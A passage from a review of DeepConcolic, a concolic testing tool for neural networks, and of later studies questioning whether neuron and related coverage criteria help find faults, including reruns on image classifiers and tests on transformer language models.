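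This makes the list of requirements much shorter. In the tutorial's Fashion-MNIST example, three layers with three features each and five intervals per feature give 45 requirements, compared with 26,916 for neuron coverage. But the features capture only 17% of the variation in the first layer's values, 19% in the second's and 47% in the third's. Tests could reach all 45 intervals and still leave most of the variation in the first two layers unexamined.

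In this example, 100 ordinary images already reached 39 of the 45 intervals. Ten iterations of linear programming produced five new tests, but none reached a new interval. The tutorial attributes this partly to approximations in the method, which can yield an input that misses its target. The pixel search produced four new tests that each reached a new interval, and one of them was adversarial.

### Sensor data and the input filter

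In the tutorial's second dataset, each input consists of 561 measurements derived from the sensors of a smartphone worn at the waist, and the network classifies the wearer's activity, such as walking, sitting or lying down. Many combinations of these measurements are physically implausible, whereas almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image. The developers therefore added a filter based on the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is relative to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The tool rejects inputs that are too isolated by this measure.

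Neuron coverage was useless on this network because a single random input scored 99.4%. The tool read most neurons' values after ReLU had set the negative ones to zero, so it counted all of those neurons as active.

Feature coverage gave more informative results, but a single seed input was no longer enough. The pixel search produced no tests in 30 attempts from one input. With 100 inputs, it raised coverage from 40% to 89% in 1,000 iterations, but none of its 111 tests was adversarial. Linear programming generated 74 tests from 100 inputs and left coverage at 40%.

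### Companion tools and the state of the code

The other three tools in the repository are TestRNN, EKiML and GUAP. TestRNN tests recurrent networks, which process sequences, and adds criteria for how their memory changes over time. In its example, it generated 10,000 tests in under ten minutes and counted 1,606 as adversarial, but only 51 of these were unique. EKiML plants and detects backdoors (hidden rules that force a chosen prediction) in decision trees and random forests. GUAP looks for a single distortion that fools a classifier on many images at once. In its example, the distortion fooled a Fashion-MNIST network on about 80% of the test images.

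A copy of the repository under the account of Yanghao Zhang, one of the contributors, has a README file titled *DeepConcolic (Testing for Deep Neural Networks)* that lists the same four tools. The installation instructions call for Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023, and TensorFlow 2.3.0, a 2020 version of the machine-learning library. The copy has no packaged releases, so users have to work from the source code and either recreate an old software environment or update the code themselves. The main repository may be more up to date, since such copies do not automatically follow changes to the original.

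## How other researchers received it, 2019 to 2026

DeepConcolic's usefulness depends on the value of the coverage it pursues, which other researchers soon questioned. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) presented *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* in the same Montreal conference session as the DeepConcolic demonstration. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were sparse there. They concluded that coverage-guided tools probably find faults because they search for adversarial changes, and that high coverage contributes little.

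The objection is that if most images have an adversarial example nearby, a tool that keeps altering images will find some whichever neurons it targets. This applies best to DeepXplore, because its search rewards disagreement between networks, whereas DeepConcolic checks labels only after its search. But DeepConcolic also makes small artificial changes to images, and its 2018 results included no random baseline that could rule out this explanation.

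### Tests of neuron coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised neuron coverage and measured the effect on the tests. They added a term to two standard adversarial attacks that rewards even activation across a layer. Giving this term more weight makes more of the inactive neurons fire. They applied the attacks to sets of 100 images, varying the weight, target layer and attack settings, to produce 2,095 test suites for six image classifiers and two steering networks.

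They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of a good test suite at several activation thresholds. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property | How they measured it | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Two standard scores for the realism of generated images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
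| Impartiality | How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with defects came from the same network under the same attack, and most others were weak. The results therefore mainly show that neuron coverage is a poor guide to defects, and are weaker evidence that it is harmful.

The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its heaviest weight. Part of this fall is expected by design, because an optimiser that has to spread activation evenly has less freedom to fool the network. The result is good evidence against adding neuron coverage (NC) to an attack as a second goal, but weaker evidence about two suites made in the same way that differ in coverage. Similarly, Harel-Canada and colleagues "do not claim that NC is useless", but warn against making it the objective of test generation. DeepConcolic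 does make it the objective, although they did not test DeepConcolic.

Their figures also show how much neuron coverage depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. When any value above zero counted, the original 100 images covered 86% of neurons on average. When each layer's values were scaled from 0 to 1, coverage fell to 23% at a threshold of 0.2 and 1.2% at 0.75. DeepConcolic uses a threshold of zero, at which ordinary images leave the least coverage for new tests to add.

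At the same 2020 conference, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, examined whether tests with higher coverage help improve a network. In ordinary software, tests that cover more code reveal more bugs, and fixing those bugs improves the program. The closest equivalent for a network is to retrain it on the inputs it got wrong. They added 2,500 adversarial images to the training data in ten steps, each time choosing the images that raised coverage most, and retrained the network after each step. Coverage rose throughout, but robustness did not rise steadily with it. They compared twelve coverage measures with eleven measures of robustness and adversarial example quality, and every correlation was between −0.4 and 0.4.

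They also found that coverage-guided tools usually made larger and more visible changes to images than gradient-based attacks. They likened the resulting images to inputs that violate a program's stated preconditions, where a failure is little evidence about the quality of the code. Retraining a network on either these images or those from a standard gradient-based attack made it more robust to the same kind of change but not to the other.

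This criticism may apply less to DeepConcolic, which Yan and colleagues did not test. The tools they studied apply preset transformations such as blurring, whereas DeepConcolic in 2018 used linear programs to keep each change as small as possible.

### The 2021 rerun

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined whether DeepConcolic's tests were plausible. They ran DeepConcolic alongside DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which resembles DeepXplore but needs only one network. They chose DeepConcolic to represent tools based on symbolic execution.

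They tested four networks trained on MNIST digits and four trained on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. One of the MNIST networks used the architecture from the 2018 DeepConcolic paper. DeepXplore and DLFuzz each started from 500 images. DeepConcolic started from one and had 12 hours, as in 2018. It ran in its "global optimisation" mode, apparently the pixel-by-pixel search that it uses for the L0 distance. The three tools reached the following neuron coverage:

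| Network | DeepConcolic | DeepXplore | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 58.1% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 64.6% | 79.1% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, 2018 architecture | 63.1% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| SVHN, ALL-CNN-A | 44.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| SVHN, ALL-CNN-B | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| SVHN, ALL-CNN-C | 45.2% | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| SVHN, VGG19 | 72.3% | 74.8% | 75.9% |

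DeepConcolic came within four percentage points of the other tools on every SVHN network, despite starting from one image. It scored well below them on three of the four MNIST networks. One of those three had DeepConcolic's own architecture, on which it had beaten DeepXplore in 2018. The two comparisons are consistent because DeepXplore also started from a single image in 2018.

The 63.1% is also far below the 2018 scores of more than 95% on MNIST. The figures are not directly comparable, because Dola and colleagues counted a neuron as active only above a threshold of 0.25, which lowers the score. They write that their coverage levels matched those in earlier work, which could be true for DeepConcolic only if the threshold accounts for nearly all of the difference.

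To judge whether the tests were valid, they trained a variational autoencoder on each dataset. This generative model learns what the training images look like and can estimate how probable a new image is. They set the cut-off between valid and invalid by comparing ordinary test images with unrelated images (clothing for MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN). The cut-off misclassified less than 2% of either set for MNIST and at most 6.2% for SVHN. They then repeated the process with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates an image's probability pixel by pixel.

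The autoencoder and PixelCNN++ both classified every DeepConcolic test on all eight networks as invalid. Their results for DLFuzz differed. On MNIST, the autoencoder rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's tests on three networks and less than 1% on the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. The result for DeepConcolic therefore depends less on the choice of model than the exact percentages for the other tools do.

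Dola and colleagues, however, report results for only one way of running DeepConcolic, a pixel search. It makes a few large changes, such as bright specks on a black background, and a generative model is likely to assign low probability to the resulting images. They do not report results for linear programming, which spreads small changes across the image. Each run's tests also descended from a single image. If the first altered image fell outside the training distribution, later ones built on it probably did too, so the hundreds of rejected tests are not independent failures.

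"Invalid" also means something different here than in DeepConcolic, which accepts any input close enough to a labelled one. A digit with twenty white specks added passes DeepConcolic's L0 check, which allows 100 changed pixels, but a generative model may assign the image a low probability. Conversely, a digit shifted two pixels to the left still looks ordinary but may fail the distance check because so many pixels change.

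Neither rule determines whether a failure matters. Dola and colleagues argue that developers waste time on failures caused by inputs the network was never meant to handle. This is reasonable for a network that only ever receives clean images, but a dirty lens or faulty sensor also produces images unlike the training data, and a person could still read a digit with twenty specks on it.

Their results are also evidence against coverage as a measure. Across all the networks, tools and criteria, invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones 72% of the time. In one example, 100 valid DeepXplore tests activated 36 of a small network's 52 neurons, and adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 42, which a tester who looked only at the score would have counted as progress. Neuron boundary coverage, which is meant to detect unusual behaviour, never exceeded 5.4% for DeepConcolic's tests,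 although both generative models had rejected all of them.

Dola and colleagues propose placing a detector in front of the network to reject unfamiliar inputs, and testing the detector and the network separately. In their view, higher coverage would then be better again, as in ordinary software, because invalid inputs could no longer inflate the network's score.

They also added the autoencoder's probability estimate to DeepXplore's search, which produced more than five times as many valid tests on MNIST. They did not try this with DeepConcolic, and they say the method is not simple to extend to other kinds of tool. One obstacle is that the estimate is not a linear function of the pixels, so it could not simply be added to DeepConcolic's linear programs.

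Dola and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may also depend on the datasets, networks and generative models they chose, and they call for tests with other detectors. Generative models can fail badly at this task. One trained on CIFAR-10, for example, can assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The team chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on them do not have this problem.

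### New criteria and language models

Research on coverage continued despite these criticisms. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025. They found a slight dip in publications in 2021, which they link to growing doubts about the criteria, and a recovery from 2022. With only about a dozen papers a year, the dip could also be chance. The survey's table for feedforward networks lists seven studies from 2023 alone that introduced new criteria.

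Many of these coverage criteria measure more than whether single neurons are on or off. Neural coverage (NLC), for example, measures how much each neuron's value varies across the tests and how neurons in the same layer vary together. Causality-aware coverage estimates which causal connections between neurons the tests reveal.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both, along with older criteria such as neuron coverage and boundary coverage, on transformers. Transformers are the architecture behind current language models, but the models tested date from 2018 to 2023 and have at most seven billion parameters.

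Their main experiment separates the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of new inputs. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets. Both had small changes to letters or words, but only the changes in the first set made the model change its answer. For instance, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" in a question changed the model's answer, but changing "How" to "Htow" did not. If coverage is sensitive to errors, the first set should increase it more than the second.

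Misclassified texts raised coverage hardly more than harmless ones did, with an average difference of about 0.3 percentage points. In decoder-only models, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 points with the misclassified texts and by 21.6 with the harmless ones. In encoder-decoder models, the harmless texts raised it more. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to be of much use to a tester. This supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that coverage rises because inputs are new, whether or not they cause errors.

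Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with less varied suites made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. The criteria ranked three such suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification cases, while random ordering would do so about one time in six. They also identified suites with a better balance of classes in 30 of 33 cases. A tester could therefore use coverage to choose a varied sample for labelling, a more modest use than finding faults.

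The new criteria did not clearly improve on the old ones. NLC fell when the team added misclassified texts, because inputs similar to existing ones reduce the average variation. A revised version ignores inputs that would lower the score, but its result depends on the order of the tests. Causality-aware coverage ranked the suites correctly every time, but so did boundary coverage, which dates from 2018.

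The team also used coverage to guide the generation of 10,000 altered texts:

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (upper bounds only) | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough to be chance. The combined gain of 4.56 percentage points is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. The guided method keeps texts that raise coverage and alters them again, so its outputs may contain more changes than the random ones, which would make errors more likely regardless of coverage. It also took up to 265 seconds more computation, and the experiment does not show how many errors random changes would have found in that time.

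Ren and colleagues left out sign-sign coverage, the strictest of the main criteria that DeepConcolic supports, because of the computation it requires. It compares every pair of tests, so the work grows with the square of the number of tests, and they estimate that it also grows with the square of the number of neurons. Measuring coverage would then take 16 times as long if both numbers doubled.

This estimate seems too high. For each pair of tests, a program can make one pass to list the neurons that switched, then check further only the layers where exactly one did. The work per pair therefore grows linearly with the number of neurons, not quadratically, though 5,000 tests still make about 12.5 million pairs. Two different texts will rarely differ by exactly one neuron in a wide layer, so the score would probably have been close to zero even if the team had computed it.

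### Concolic testing without coverage

In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) alternated concrete runs with constraint solving, as DeepConcolic does, but dropped coverage as the goal. They argue that covering more of a network's structure need not lead to inputs that change its prediction. Their tester ranks unexplored branches by how much the neurons involved influence the current prediction. They note that earlier work had also used concolic testing to check networks for fairness.

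The tester builds on PyCT, a concolic tool for ordinary Python programs. Hong and colleagues rewrote the transformer's calculations as plain Python so PyCT could record each comparison the program makes and try to reverse it. Most of these comparisons come from softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, because a standard implementation first finds the largest score in each row.

Softmax also uses exponentials, which Hong and colleagues' solver encoding cannot handle. Their tester replaces the inputs to these exponentials with the values from the current run, so its constraints only approximate the network. DeepConcolic's linear programs for ReLU networks need no such approximation. To avoid false reports, Hong and colleagues run the original network on every proposed input and count only those whose label actually changes.

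The evaluation covered three small transformers and two convolutional networks, with 100 CIFAR-10 images for each. The tester could change a single input value and had 900 seconds per image. It changed the label in 60% of cases, compared with 15% for differential evolution, a search method that sees only the network's outputs. On the transformers alone, the figures were 47% and 7%. Differential evolution may have reached its query limit before the time ran out, in which case the comparison is less even than the shared time limit suggests.

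The evidence for ranking branches by influence is mixed. On one transformer, the tester's combined rule, which weighs influence against the length of the path to a branch, succeeded on 60 of 100 images, with a median time of 230 seconds. Taking branches in the order they appeared succeeded on 56, with a median of 468 seconds. But ranking by path length alone also succeeded on 60 images, with a median of 239 seconds, while ranking by influence alone succeeded on only 40. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying short paths first. The times exclude the calculation of the influence scores.

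Hong and colleagues also do not report a simpler baseline, trying every setting of the one preselected value that the tester changes. An ordinary image allows only 256 settings for that value, so this would take 256 runs of the network and no solver. They did try random settings for the same value, which succeeded on only 1–5% of images.
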